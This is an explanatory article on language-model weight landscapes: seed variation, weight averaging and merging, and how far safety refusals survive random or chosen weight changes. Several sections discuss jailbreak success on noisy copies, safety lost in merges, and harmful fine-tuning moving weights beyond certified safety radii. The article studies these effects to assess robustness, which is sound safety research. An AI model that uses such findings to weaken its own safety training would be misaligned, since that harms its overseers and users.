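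Seeds matter much less for many ordinary skills. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes and found generally consistent results, apart from a few outlier runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports a median gap of 0.020, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best and worst of three seeds on grammar tests. The larger gaps tended to occur on constructions the models had learned poorly.

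A similar pattern appears in next-token predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far the predicted probabilities of differently seeded models diverge. Models agreed more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words. Later in training, larger models began to agree more again, but smaller models did not, so the jailbreak results from billion-weight models may not apply to much larger ones.

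Whether a model succeeds or fails on unfamiliar inputs sometimes depends on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition and tested on sums of a different length. Across seeds, the runs split by accuracy into a successful group and a failing group, so the average accuracy was not typical of either.

These studies suggest that the seed matters most where the training data constrain behaviour least. The two-weight model is the extreme case, since its solutions agree completely on every training input but not at all on (1, −1). Jailbreaks are unusual inputs by design, so responses to them are likely to vary more across seeds than responses to a standard benchmark.

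Two models can also behave alike in every test and still respond differently to later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, copied one partly trained model and gave the copies different text for a last short stretch of pretraining. After identical instruction training, a copy that had finished on safety text and one that had finished on web text matched within about a point on refusal, capability and instruction following. Identical further training, on pairs of better and worse answers, then lowered refusal by 24.0 points in the first and 32.2 in the second. (Here the last data differed, not the seed, and the advantage almost vanished when the original model had already seen four trillion tokens.)

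### Behaviour along the path

Comparing separate runs doesn't show whether behaviour varies within a single connected region. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the models along a low-loss path are generally different functions rather than relabelled copies of one model, and make different predictions on test inputs.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2022 study by Yunis and colleagues, reprinted in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). They found that when several training runs shared an early phase, the whole region spanned by their final weight vectors had low loss, including mixtures of many models. This is a stricter test than checking lines between pairs of models. Yet they found only a small number of test examples that every final model got right, even when each model had high accuracy.

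The language models at the two ends of a path may be deliberately different. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes an "Instruct" version of a model with a "Thinking" version, and argues that the mixtures remain well behaved because no significant barrier separates the two. *Diffract* (2026) reports on copies of one checkpoint that were trained on mathematics, code, general text or instructions. Mixtures of two copies scored worse than the weighted average of the copies' own scores when the original checkpoint had seen only 20 billion tokens, but better when it had seen four trillion. More pretraining seems to make specialised models easier to mix, though the models being mixed remain different.

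Performance on unfamiliar data can even improve along a path while loss on familiar data stays almost constant. Zhang and colleagues measured loss on a collection of stories along the bent path between an AdamW model and a Muon model, both trained on Wikipedia text. Loss on Wikipedia stayed close to the weighted average of the ends, while loss on the stories dipped below it. They saw the same pattern with other pairs of datasets. Models along the path therefore performed differently on stories even though the barrier on Wikipedia was small.

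### When loss can stand in for behaviour

Without alignment, a barrier between two models is little evidence that they behave differently, since even copies of the same network can have one if their neurons are ordered differently. A barrier that remains after a thorough search for an alignment is stronger evidence. If the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues holds, such a barrier suggests that the models use different mechanisms and should be tested separately on unfamiliar inputs. But the search may have missed a better alignment, and the RoBERTa result suggests that models separated by a barrier may not differ in any way that a given diagnostic set can detect.

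A missing barrier is much weaker evidence that two models behave alike. One might hope to fix this by adding the unfamiliar inputs to the training data, but the loss is an average and rare inputs contribute little to it. Suppose a fraction p of the two-weight model's training examples have the input (1, −1) and the rest have (1, 1), and the correct answer is always 1. The loss becomes

L(w₁, w₂) = (1 − p)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + p(w₁ − w₂ − 1)².

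Now only (1, 0) has zero loss. The solution (0, 1) gets every rare input wrong, so its loss is 4p. If one example in 10,000 is of the rare kind, that loss is 0.0004, which a tester could easily mistake for noise. The barrier formula doesn't show the difference either. At a fraction t of the way from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the loss is 4pt², which never exceeds 4pt, the weighted average of the losses at the two ends, so the barrier is zero for any value of p.

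For a behaviour such as refusing a rare kind of dangerous request, it is therefore safer to measure that behaviour directly along the path. Lubana and colleagues build this idea into a stricter condition called mechanistic connectivity, which also requires the loss to stay low when each attribute of the data is changed in turn. In the two-weight example, a test with mismatched shapes and backgrounds would expose the problem. But someone has to think of varying the background first, and nobody has a complete list of the attributes that matter for a large language model.

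## Why does averaging weights work, and when does it fail?

The midpoint of the line between two checkpoints is itself a complete set of weights, and developers sometimes release it. The simplest kind of weight averaging uses checkpoints from a single training run. Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging, which works this way, in 2018, according to *QAM* (2026), a paper on checkpoint merging. A simple average counts every checkpoint equally. An exponential moving average favours recent checkpoints, using the update

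new average = α × newest checkpoint + (1 − α) × old average,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The choice seems to matter little late in training. ByteDance's AI research team found that the differences between averaging schemes faded as training went on, as ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, reports. On GPT-2 Small, equal counting gave the lowest loss in *Extra-Merge* (2026).

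A model soup averages several models that share their starting weights and their purpose but differ in seed or training settings. Merging is a looser term, which often means combining models with different skills, such as mathematics and coding. One formula covers soups and many merges:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + λ_K(θ_K − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the shared starting point, each difference θ_k − θ₀ is a "task vector", and λ_k sets how much of it to add. If the λs sum to 1, the result is a weighted average of the K models. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of language-model agents, justifies this averaging by arguing that models with a common start remain linearly connected. That is often true, but the BERT models separated by a barrier also had a common start.

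### Released models that no training step produced

The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B is the average of three checkpoints from midtraining, a short stage on selected data that follows most of pretraining. The checkpoints came from three runs on the same data in different orders. The 13B and 32B versions are each the average of four checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that in tests on six data mixtures, averages of three checkpoints always matched or beat the best single checkpoint.

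For the 32-billion-weight base model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers averaged twice. They first combined two midtraining runs with different seeds, with these benchmark scores:

| Weights | Mathematics | Code | Science questions | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 66.8 | 38.4 | 74.6 | 75.9 |
| Second run | 65.4 | 39.3 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Average of the two | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 76.9 |

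They then trained the average on long documents and averaged the last three checkpoints of that run.

No training run passed through any of these released weight vectors, though chat versions are usually trained further, starting from the average. This makes a model's development harder to follow. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) represents OLMo 2 7B and 13B with one midtraining run each, because the released models are merges. This shortcut is reasonable if nearby solutions in the same region share the same bias, but risky if bias varies between them.

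Averaging doesn't always help. The OLMo 2 32B average scored 53.9 in mathematics, two points above its best ingredient, but 75.0 on MMLU, where one ingredient scored 75.5. Early tests on Olmo 3 7B showed no gains like those of the 32B model, so its developers used a single midtraining run. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested equal averages and blends that gave the final checkpoint 80% or 90% of the total. None was consistently better, and the paper kept the single checkpoint already selected.

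### Errors that cancel

Suppose that the loss around the best weights is shaped like a bowl. For one weight w with its best value at w*, the loss is

L(w) = L* + ½h(w − w*)²,

where L* is the lowest loss and h is the curvature, a measure of how steeply the sides rise. Training uses random batches of data, so each solution misses w* by some random deviation. If the deviations have mean zero and variance s², the expected extra loss of one solution is ½hs². The average of K independent deviations has variance s²/K, so the expected extra loss of the averaged solution is only

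½hs²/K.

With h = 2 and s = 0.2, a single solution has an expected extra loss of 0.04. Averaging four solutions cuts this to 0.01, and averaging ten cuts it to 0.004. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, but each contributes a term of this form, so the total also falls by a factor of K.

Checkpoints from one run are not independent, because each starts from the one before. If any two deviations have correlation ρ, the expected extra loss of the average becomes

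½hs²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten checkpoints lowers the loss in the example from 0.04 to 0.022, and adding more checkpoints can't bring it below 0.02. Leaving some distance between checkpoints therefore helps. But if they are too far apart, the older ones may come from before the run reached the bottom of the bowl. Their deviations then share a direction and don't cancel. ByteDance Seed saw this early in training, at 204 billion tokens, when merging checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart gave worse results than not merging.

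ByteDance Seed also derives a condition under which the averaged model has a lower loss than the mean loss of its members, and suggests that it holds most easily when their deviations point in opposing directions. But in a bowl, the condition holds whenever the members differ in a direction along which the loss curves, and the directions of their deviations only determine the size of the gain. Even in a bowl, the average may not beat the best member, which is what a developer wants. If three solutions miss w* by 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in the same direction, their average misses it by 0.2 and is worse than the first.

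The argument also explains why averaging resembles annealing, which means lowering the learning rate (the size of the training steps) towards the end of a run. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep bouncing around the bottom of the bowl. Annealing reduces this bouncing, while averaging cancels much of it afterwards. ByteDance Seed split a run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens, annealed one copy and kept the other's learning rate constant. Averages of checkpoints from the second copy beat the annealed model early on and roughly matched it later. Before annealing, averaging raised scores on HumanEval, a coding test, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion.

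After annealing, s is small, so averaging can improve the model less, which may be why it didn't help the German and English model. Averaging did help OLMo 2 after annealing, probably because it combined separate runs, whose deviations are closer to independent.

### Averaging across a barrier

The argument fails when the solutions lie in different bowls. Take a network with one weight, y = w²x, where the correct output is x. Its squared loss at x = 1 is (w² − 1)², with minima at w = 1 and w = −1. The solutions 0.9 and 1.1 have losses of about 0.04, and their average, 1, has a loss of zero. The solutions 0.9 and −1.1 also have losses of about 0.04, but their average, −0.1, has a loss of 0.98.

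Each solution is still only 0.1 from its nearest minimum, and the two errors could still be independent. But the solutions lie near different minima, and the loss curves downwards near w = 0. The argument for averaging assumes that both solutions scatter around the same minimum and that the loss curves upwards everywhere between them.

A soup of three or more models also needs low loss in the region enclosed by the models, not just on the lines between pairs. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on the plane through three fine-tuned BERT models and found a slight rise in the middle, even when all three came from the same group. They suggest that loss barriers may explain why soups had worked less well for text classifiers than for image classifiers.

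### One region or two on the same task?

Gueta and colleagues make the broadest case that fine-tuned models share a region. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 36 English classification datasets, usually with five seeds each. In a clustering test with 20 seeds, they compared the directions of the models' task vectors and grouped the models by dataset with 98% accuracy. Clustering by ordinary distance did not work well, so models fine-tuned on the same dataset share a direction from the pretrained weights more clearly than a location. The same method sorted models into three task types (entailment, topic and sentiment) with 90% accuracy.

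They then tested random weighted averages of five models fine-tuned on MNLI, the entailment dataset on which Juneja and colleagues found two groups. These averages lie in the models' convex hull, the smallest region that contains the five models and every straight line between its points. On MNLI, every average had a lower loss than every model fine-tuned on another dataset, and averages beat the original MNLI models in 88% of comparisons. Averages of models trained on several entailment datasets beat the originals in 96.7% of comparisons, and averages of models trained on a mixed group of tasks did so in 90%.

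Performance quickly became poor, however, when Gueta and colleagues extended the line between two models beyond its ends. A bowl-shaped loss would explain some of this decline. Starting at one solution and going twice as far as the second gives a deviation of 2δ₂ − δ₁, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the deviations of the two solutions. Its variance is 5s², so the expected extra loss is five times that of a single solution. Fine-tuning thus seems to leave models near the edge of a good region, with better models towards its centre.

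The centre was also a good starting point for further training. For each of twelve target datasets, Gueta and colleagues averaged the models fine-tuned on the others, then trained only a small subset of the weights on the target. Compared with starting from the original RoBERTa, accuracy was higher on nine datasets, about equal on two and lower on one. They report an average gain of 3.06 points in their abstract, but the gains they list for the individual datasets average 4.03. More than 60% of the total gain comes from three datasets (RTE, MNLI and QNLI), which all test whether one text supports or answers another. The centre used for each of these included models trained on the other two, so much of the benefit may be ordinary transfer between related tasks.

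These results seem to conflict with the two groups that Juneja and colleagues found, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Gueta and colleagues | Juneja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | RoBERTa-base | BERT-base |
| Batch size | 256 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
| MNLI models in the path tests | 5 | 100 |
| Classifier head between models | refitted at each point | averaged with the other weights |

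With only five seeds, a second group of RoBERTa models could have gone unnoticed. Of the 100 BERT models, 12 were in the smaller group. If RoBERTa had a smaller group of the same proportion, five random seeds would all land in the larger group about 53% of the time. The clustering test used more seeds, but it looked for one cluster per dataset, so it would not have revealed two groups within MNLI.

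The base model probably matters too, since the RoBERTa models that Juneja and colleagues trained showed no clear groups. But those models also had barriers, so the choice of base model can't account for the barriers.

Refitting the head, the final layer that turns the network's internal representation into a label, can remove a barrier of high loss between two solutions. Gueta and colleagues needed to compare models trained for different tasks, so at each point they evaluated, they froze the rest of the network and trained a new head. For example, consider y = abx, where a is the body of the network, b is the head, and the correct output is x. The solutions (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) are both perfect, but their midpoint, (2.125, 2.125), outputs about 4.5x and has a squared loss of 12.4 at x = 1. Refitting b to 0.47 brings the loss back to zero. A refitted head therefore tests whether the body still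 contains the information needed for the task, which is a weaker requirement than the averaged model working without refitting.

Juneja and colleagues found evidence that the head contributes to the barriers. When they trained the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model, the barriers shrank dramatically and the strong grouping disappeared. But the head can't be the only cause, because one of 48 models still fell outside the main group on a grammar task where only the order of the data varied.

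Batch size may also matter, because larger batches make training steps less random, but neither study isolates its effect. The two results are compatible on current evidence. Fine-tuning from shared weights usually leads to one region but sometimes to a second, and refitting the head makes the boundary between them harder to detect. Gueta and colleagues also found that fine-tuning from a second pretrained copy of RoBERTa led to separate clusters, and concluded that each ability has many regions.

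### Merging different skills

Models trained for different tasks don't scatter around a shared minimum, so averaging them cancels less random error. It also dilutes what each model learned. An equal average of seven specialists moves only a seventh of the way along each task vector. If the loss is quadratic and the other six models don't interfere, that step removes about 27% of the extra loss on each task, since 1 − (6/7)² ≈ 0.27.

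Averaging can severely reduce performance in practice. In *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026), a specialist scores 82.1 on MNLI, the average of seven specialists scores 55.1, and the pretrained model scores 33.0. On SST2, a sentiment task, the specialist scores 91.2, the average 52.5, and the pretrained model 50.9. These models were tested without further training, which may be one reason the results look so much worse than those of Gueta and colleagues.

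More elaborate methods are meant to limit the damage. TIES drops the smallest changes. Where a weight rose in some specialists and fell in others, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. On eight language tasks with RoBERTa specialists, *Saliency-Aware Model Merging* (2026) reports an average normalised score of 64.7 for TIES and 87.1 for its own method.

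Averaging can also help a model keep an old skill while it learns a new one. In *Soup to Go*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a new task and periodically averaged its current weights with a checkpoint from before that task. This worked about as well as mixing in 5% to 10% of the old training data, and better than averaging once at the end. The effect resembles a penalty on moving far from the old weights.

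### Does safety training survive a merge?

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained two specialists from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks. The table gives results in percent. The refusal specialist trained on 262,000 examples, except in the last row, where it trained on 9,000 to match the grading specialist.

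| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Equal average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Equal average, matched data | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |

Three other merging methods gave the same pattern on the full data, with refusal at 81% to 85% and grading accuracy at 12.9% or less. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the pattern to the sizes of the weight changes. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer.

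Matching the amount of data did not improve the equal average's grading, so size can't explain everything. Guessing among four grades should be right about a quarter of the time, so scores of 0.3% and 12.7% suggest that the models often failed to give a valid grade. The merged model may have lost the answer format as well as, or instead of, the ability to recognise harm. Either way, a developer who tested only refusal would have missed the change.

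Choudhary and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. But this doesn't always happen. In Choudhary and colleagues' own experiment, the grading specialist refused almost no jailbreaks, yet its average with the refusal specialist refused 81%. The safety of the models being merged is therefore not enough to predict the safety of the result. The experiment covered one pair of specialists with a billion weights each, and soups of models with the same safety training may well be more predictable.

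### Good performance without uniform behaviour

The success of averaging is good evidence for a region of low loss, but the variance argument gives no information about directions in which the loss is flat, because when h = 0 the extra loss is zero however far apart the solutions are. In the earlier two-weight model, the average of the shape-only and background-only solutions also has zero training loss, but it outputs 0 when shape and background conflict, which neither solution does.

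McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the 100 BERT models behind the two groups for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. But on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. When Juneja and colleagues interpolated between models that did badly on such tests, the loss on the tests was significantly lower in the middle than at the ends, though accuracy didn't consistently improve. Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore changed even between models in the same low-loss group.

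Averaging could still make that behaviour more repeatable. If an output changes roughly in proportion to the weights, averaging K independent runs divides its variance by K. Two soups of ten runs each would then differ about a third as much as two single runs. But the soups would still share the runs' average behaviour, so if most runs rely on a shortcut, the soups probably will too.

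## How much random noise can a model's weights absorb?

Averaging weights only tests points between solutions that training has already found. Researchers add random noise to one trained model's weights and test the noisy copies to learn how far a good region extends in other directions. If a behaviour existed only at the exact stored weights, almost any noise would destroy it.

### A safety basin

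Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, gave the first account of what they call a safety basin. They tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each model they drew a random direction d and rescaled it layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = ‖θᵢ‖ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖,

where θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i and ‖ ‖ for length. They then tested the weights θ + αd̂ for values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. With α = 0.1, for example, every layer moves by a tenth of its own length. The rescaling makes models easier to compare, because networks that compute the same function can have weights of very different sizes.

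Each noisy copy received 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. Any answer in which a keyword search found no stock refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. Near α = 0, all four models stayed about as safe as the originals. Farther from 0, refusals disappeared abruptly.

Gibberish contains no refusal phrases either, so this test could count a model broken by noise as unsafe. Peng and colleagues report that the noisy models still wrote fluently where attacks succeeded. The search for refusal phrases also wrongly counted some outputs as refusals, because the base version of Llama-2, which has no safety training, sometimes repeated the chat model's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation).

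To compare models, the team defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average over α of [S_max − S(α)], using only points where S(α) < S_max.

S(α) is the percentage of attacks that succeed, S_max is 100, and α is drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. The team averaged the result over three random directions. Llama-3 scored 90.4 when given Llama-2's system prompt, Llama-2 scored 85.3, Mistral 82.0 and Vicuna 77.4. On the full set of 520 requests, attacks succeeded at most 2.5% of the time against any of the four models with their original weights. Models that look almost equally safe at their original weights can therefore differ considerably in how safe they are at nearby weights.

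Read literally, the formula measures the basin's depth but not its width. If one model refuses every attack up to α = 0.1 and none beyond, and another does the same up to α = 0.3, both score 100, because the average leaves out points where every attack succeeds. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width for later work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which averages over 100 directions, describes VISAGE as a measure of the basin's volume, but that would be right only if the average included the points where every attack succeeds.

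The safety basin depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. An older Mistral model scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one. For an older Vicuna model with no system prompt, some copies with slightly noisy weights were safer than the original.

Successful jailbreaks were more fragile than refusals. Four of six published jailbreaks worked on the stored Llama-2 weights, but some nearby noisy copies resisted them much better, and Vicuna showed the same pattern. Researchers had developed these prompts against the original models, which may explain why they depended on the exact weights. Six prompts is a small sample, and attackers could search for prompts that work on many noisy copies at once. Still, the result suggests that a refusal can persist across a region of nearby weights even when a particular jailbreak works only close to the original weight vector.

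### How wide is the floor?

As described earlier, Chen and colleagues found flat floors for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. They add noise with the same standard deviation, σ, to every weight in every layer. In a layer whose typical weight is 0.02, σ = 0.003 would correspond to α = 0.15 in Peng and colleagues' units.

A model has a σ-basin on a benchmark if

S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ τ,

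where S is now a score between 0 and 1 (higher is better), ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ on every weight, E is the average over that noise, and τ is the loss of score one is willing to accept. A claim about a σ-basin means little unless it comes with a value of τ, as the coding scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from Alibaba, make clear. The table follows one random direction. The lengths assume 7.6 billion weights.

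| Noise per weight | Length of the move | Coding score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88 |
| 0.001 | 87 | 89 |
| 0.002 | 174 | 86 |
| 0.003 | 262 | 80 |
| 0.004 | 349 | 74 |
| 0.005 | 436 | 45 |
| 0.006 | 523 | 0 |

At 0.003 the coding score has dropped by eight points, so the range up to there counts as a basin if τ is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05. The range over which scores don't change at all is shorter, ending at 0.0015 for mathematics and general knowledge and at 0.001 for safety, according to Chen and colleagues. The widths also vary between models. The safety basin is about as wide as the general knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

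Larger models tolerate more noise. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the one with half a billion weights has no clear floor, and the floor of the 32-billion model is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion model. Ito and colleagues found that wide image classifiers absorb noise better than narrow ones. They explain that they fixed the total length of the noise, which a wider network spreads over more weights. This can't explain the Qwen result, because there the noise per weight is fixed and the total length grows with the model. At σ = 0.003, the total length is about 67 for the smallest model and 540 for the largest.

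*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models also tolerate a harsher kind of noise better. It replaced weights with random values that kept the original rank order, average and spread. An 8-billion-weight Llama model's perplexity stayed within 1.6 times the original after 56% of the network was randomised this way. A 135-million-weight model's perplexity was five times the original after a third was randomised. The kind of change mattered far more than the number of weights changed. When the average and spread could drift, randomising just two blocks of layers raised perplexity more than 100,000-fold in every model tested.

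Whether training widens the basin is less clear. Chen and colleagues saw it widen in one model with 127 million weights. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the reverse in models of 15 to 90 million weights trained on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured how far noise shifts the predicted probabilities at successive checkpoints of five public models. The shift grew during training, but in the two models whose learning rate was constant for most of the run, it stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall and then rose sharply.

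One side may be measuring how much noise the right answer survives, and the other how far noise moves the probabilities. Suppose the right answer leads the next-best one by m, and each unit of noise can reduce that lead by s. The answer then survives noise of up to m/s. If further training doubles s and triples m, the basin becomes 50% wider even though the same noise moves the probabilities twice as much. This is only a guess without measurements of both m and s on the same checkpoints, and the direct evidence for widening comes from a single small model.

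For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues report with 99% confidence that moving the weights in over 90% of random directions at σ = 0.01 leaves the safety score completely unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. In their raw scores, safety stays unchanged only up to σ = 0.001, and coding has collapsed by the time σ reaches 0.006. Their description of the test also gives a range that stops at 0.003. Refusals may survive more noise than other skills do, since the sample answers they print for σ = 0.01 are fluent refusals. Still, it seems safer to trust the claim only up to about 0.003.

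### Is the floor made by the scoring?

Peng and colleagues concluded that only safety has a basin, because their models' scores on mathematics, history and policy questions declined gradually as soon as noise was added. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scoring, since Peng and colleagues marked safety as pass or fail but measured capability with probabilities.

Pass-or-fail marking could create a floor. Suppose a model always picks its most likely next token, and noise lowers the probability of the right one from 0.95 to 0.6 and then to 0.4, where another token overtakes it. The loss on that token, −ln(probability), rises from 0.05 to 0.51 to 0.92, while the mark stays at 1 for the first two probabilities and drops to 0 at the third.

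This matters for safety because deployed models often sample each token according to its probability. If noise cuts the chance of a refusal from 99.9% to 90%, a test that always takes the most likely answer will show no change, but a model that samples its answers would comply with about 100 of 1,000 identical requests instead of about one.

Chen and colleagues reply that answers stay correct while the wording changes. To support this, they asked copies of Qwen2.5-7B with noise added to their weights for a plan to hack a government database. They always took the most likely token, so any difference between the responses came from the noise. All nine copies refused, but their explanations and offers of help differed.

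This shows that the noise was large enough to change some tokens. However, every refusal printed in the paper begins "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with". These opening words determine whether the model refuses, and they stayed the same, as we would expect if they had a large margin and the later words had a small one. Noisy copies solving the same mathematics problem by different routes would be better evidence.

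The steep sides of the basin support Chen and colleagues' view. The coding score fell from 74% to 11% as the noise rose from 0.004 to 0.0055. If each question had its own threshold and the thresholds were spread out, the average score would have fallen gradually. Marking alone wouldn't make so many questions fail together, which suggests that something general broke down in the model.

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel. If a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, noise could turn eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right without affecting the score. This can't happen at a safety score of 100%, because there are no failures to offset new ones, so a flat line there means that the model still refused every request. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) changed the weights at a sensitive checkpoint by a factor of about 10⁻⁵ and then trained for another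 200 steps. The validation loss stayed close to that of an unperturbed run, but 16.2% of benchmark answers were different.

### The worst direction

Random noise is no more likely to point in a harmful direction than in any other. To find a harmful direction, Chen and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the change of a given length that raises the loss most. Along these worst-case directions, they found no range of steps over which performance held steady. Every benchmark they plotted had already reached its worst value at the smallest step they tried, so the plots don't show how far the weights can move before performance starts to fall.

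A single unit in a network shows why random noise can have much less effect than a chosen change of the same size. If the unit adds up 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1 and multiplied by its own weight, random noise of 0.003 on every weight typically changes the sum by 0.003 × √4,096 ≈ 0.19, because most of the contributions cancel. Raising each weight by 0.003 where the input is 1 and lowering it by 0.003 where the input is −1 is a change of the same length, but the contributions all add up, so the sum changes by 0.003 × 4,096 ≈ 12.3. That is √4,096 = 64 times as much, and the ratio grows as layers get wider. Large models can therefore be more tolerant of random noise and still be very sensitive to a chosen change.

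### What noise tolerance can guarantee

A theorem nevertheless turns tolerance of random noise into a guarantee against small enough changes in any direction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved its exact form for noise added to a classifier's inputs. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to weights. Bansal and colleagues trained image classifiers to give prearranged wrong labels to a secret set of pictures, so that an owner could recognise a stolen copy. They guaranteed that this mark would survive any change to the weights below a certain length. Chen and colleagues use the same theorem for fine-tuning.

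Let p be the average score of a model's noisy copies, between 0 and 1. If someone moves the original weights by a distance r in any direction and adds the same kind of noise again, the new average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. The noisy copies form a cloud around the stored weights, and moving the stored weights by r moves the whole cloud. If 90% of the copies refuse a request, the move does the most harm when the failing 10% lie where it increases the cloud's density by the largest factor, which is as far as possible in the direction of the move. The worst arrangement is therefore a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, with every weight vector beyond it failing.

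Only the component of the noise along the path decides whether a copy lands beyond the wall. That component is normal with standard deviation σ, so for 10% of copies to fail, the wall must stand 1.28σ from the centre. A move of r towards it leaves a distance of 1.28σ − r, and the share of copies still on the safe side is Φ(1.28 − r/σ). Any other arrangement of the failures does less damage. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the values Chen and colleagues use for Qwen2.5-7B on safety, the formula gives:

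| Length of the move | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The theorem guarantees a majority of safe answers only for arbitrary moves shorter than about 0.0038, while the model tolerates random moves of length about 260, some 68,000 times as long. Cohen and colleagues also show that no proof using only p and σ can give a larger radius, since the real model might contain exactly such a wall.

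Making the model more reliable under noise by raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 extends the radius only from 0.0038 to 0.0093. Chen and colleagues list a guaranteed radius of 0.01 for this model, which would require p to be about 0.9996. A larger σ extends the radius in proportion, but only if p stays high, and the coding scores show how quickly p can fall. Chen and colleagues widened the basin of a small model by adding noise during its training.

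The guarantee is also limited to the average over noisy copies of the weights, so in effect it applies to a region and not to the single weight vector that developers usually release. In principle, that vector could perform badly even if nearly all its neighbours perform well. To benefit from the theorem, a developer would have to add fresh noise to the weights before using the model, which would reduce its quality somewhat.

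### Fine-tuning and rounding are much larger

Chen and colleagues measured how far several kinds of further training moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights. The table compares these distances with the radius of 0.0038 and adds an estimate for rounding.

| Change | Length | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Brief training on harmful requests | 0.071 | 18 |
| Training on general instructions, small steps | 0.25 | 65 |
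| Rounding to 16 bits (estimate) | about 3 | 800 |
| Training on general instructions, larger steps | 3.14 | 820 |
| From base model to chat model | 26 | 6,800 |
| From chat model to long-context version | 152 | 40,000 |

All of these changes are far larger than the guaranteed radius, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that common kinds of fine-tuning stay inside the basin, because the distances are below 251, their figure for the length of the noise. However, their list includes DeepSeek's reasoning version of a related mathematics model, which lies 359 from its starting point. More importantly, the comparison ignores direction, so a move of 26 could leave the basin even though random moves of 250 do not.

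Most language models store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding a more precise weight to the nearest value causes a typical error of 0.000035. For 7.6 billion weights near 0.02, the rounding errors together form a vector of length about 3. This vector would fit inside the radius only if typical weights were smaller than about 0.00004.

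In the same format, the smallest possible change to a weight near 0.02 is 0.00012. Changing about 1,000 weights by that amount would produce a total change of length 0.0038, so the guarantee covers a change of this size to one weight in every 7.6 million.

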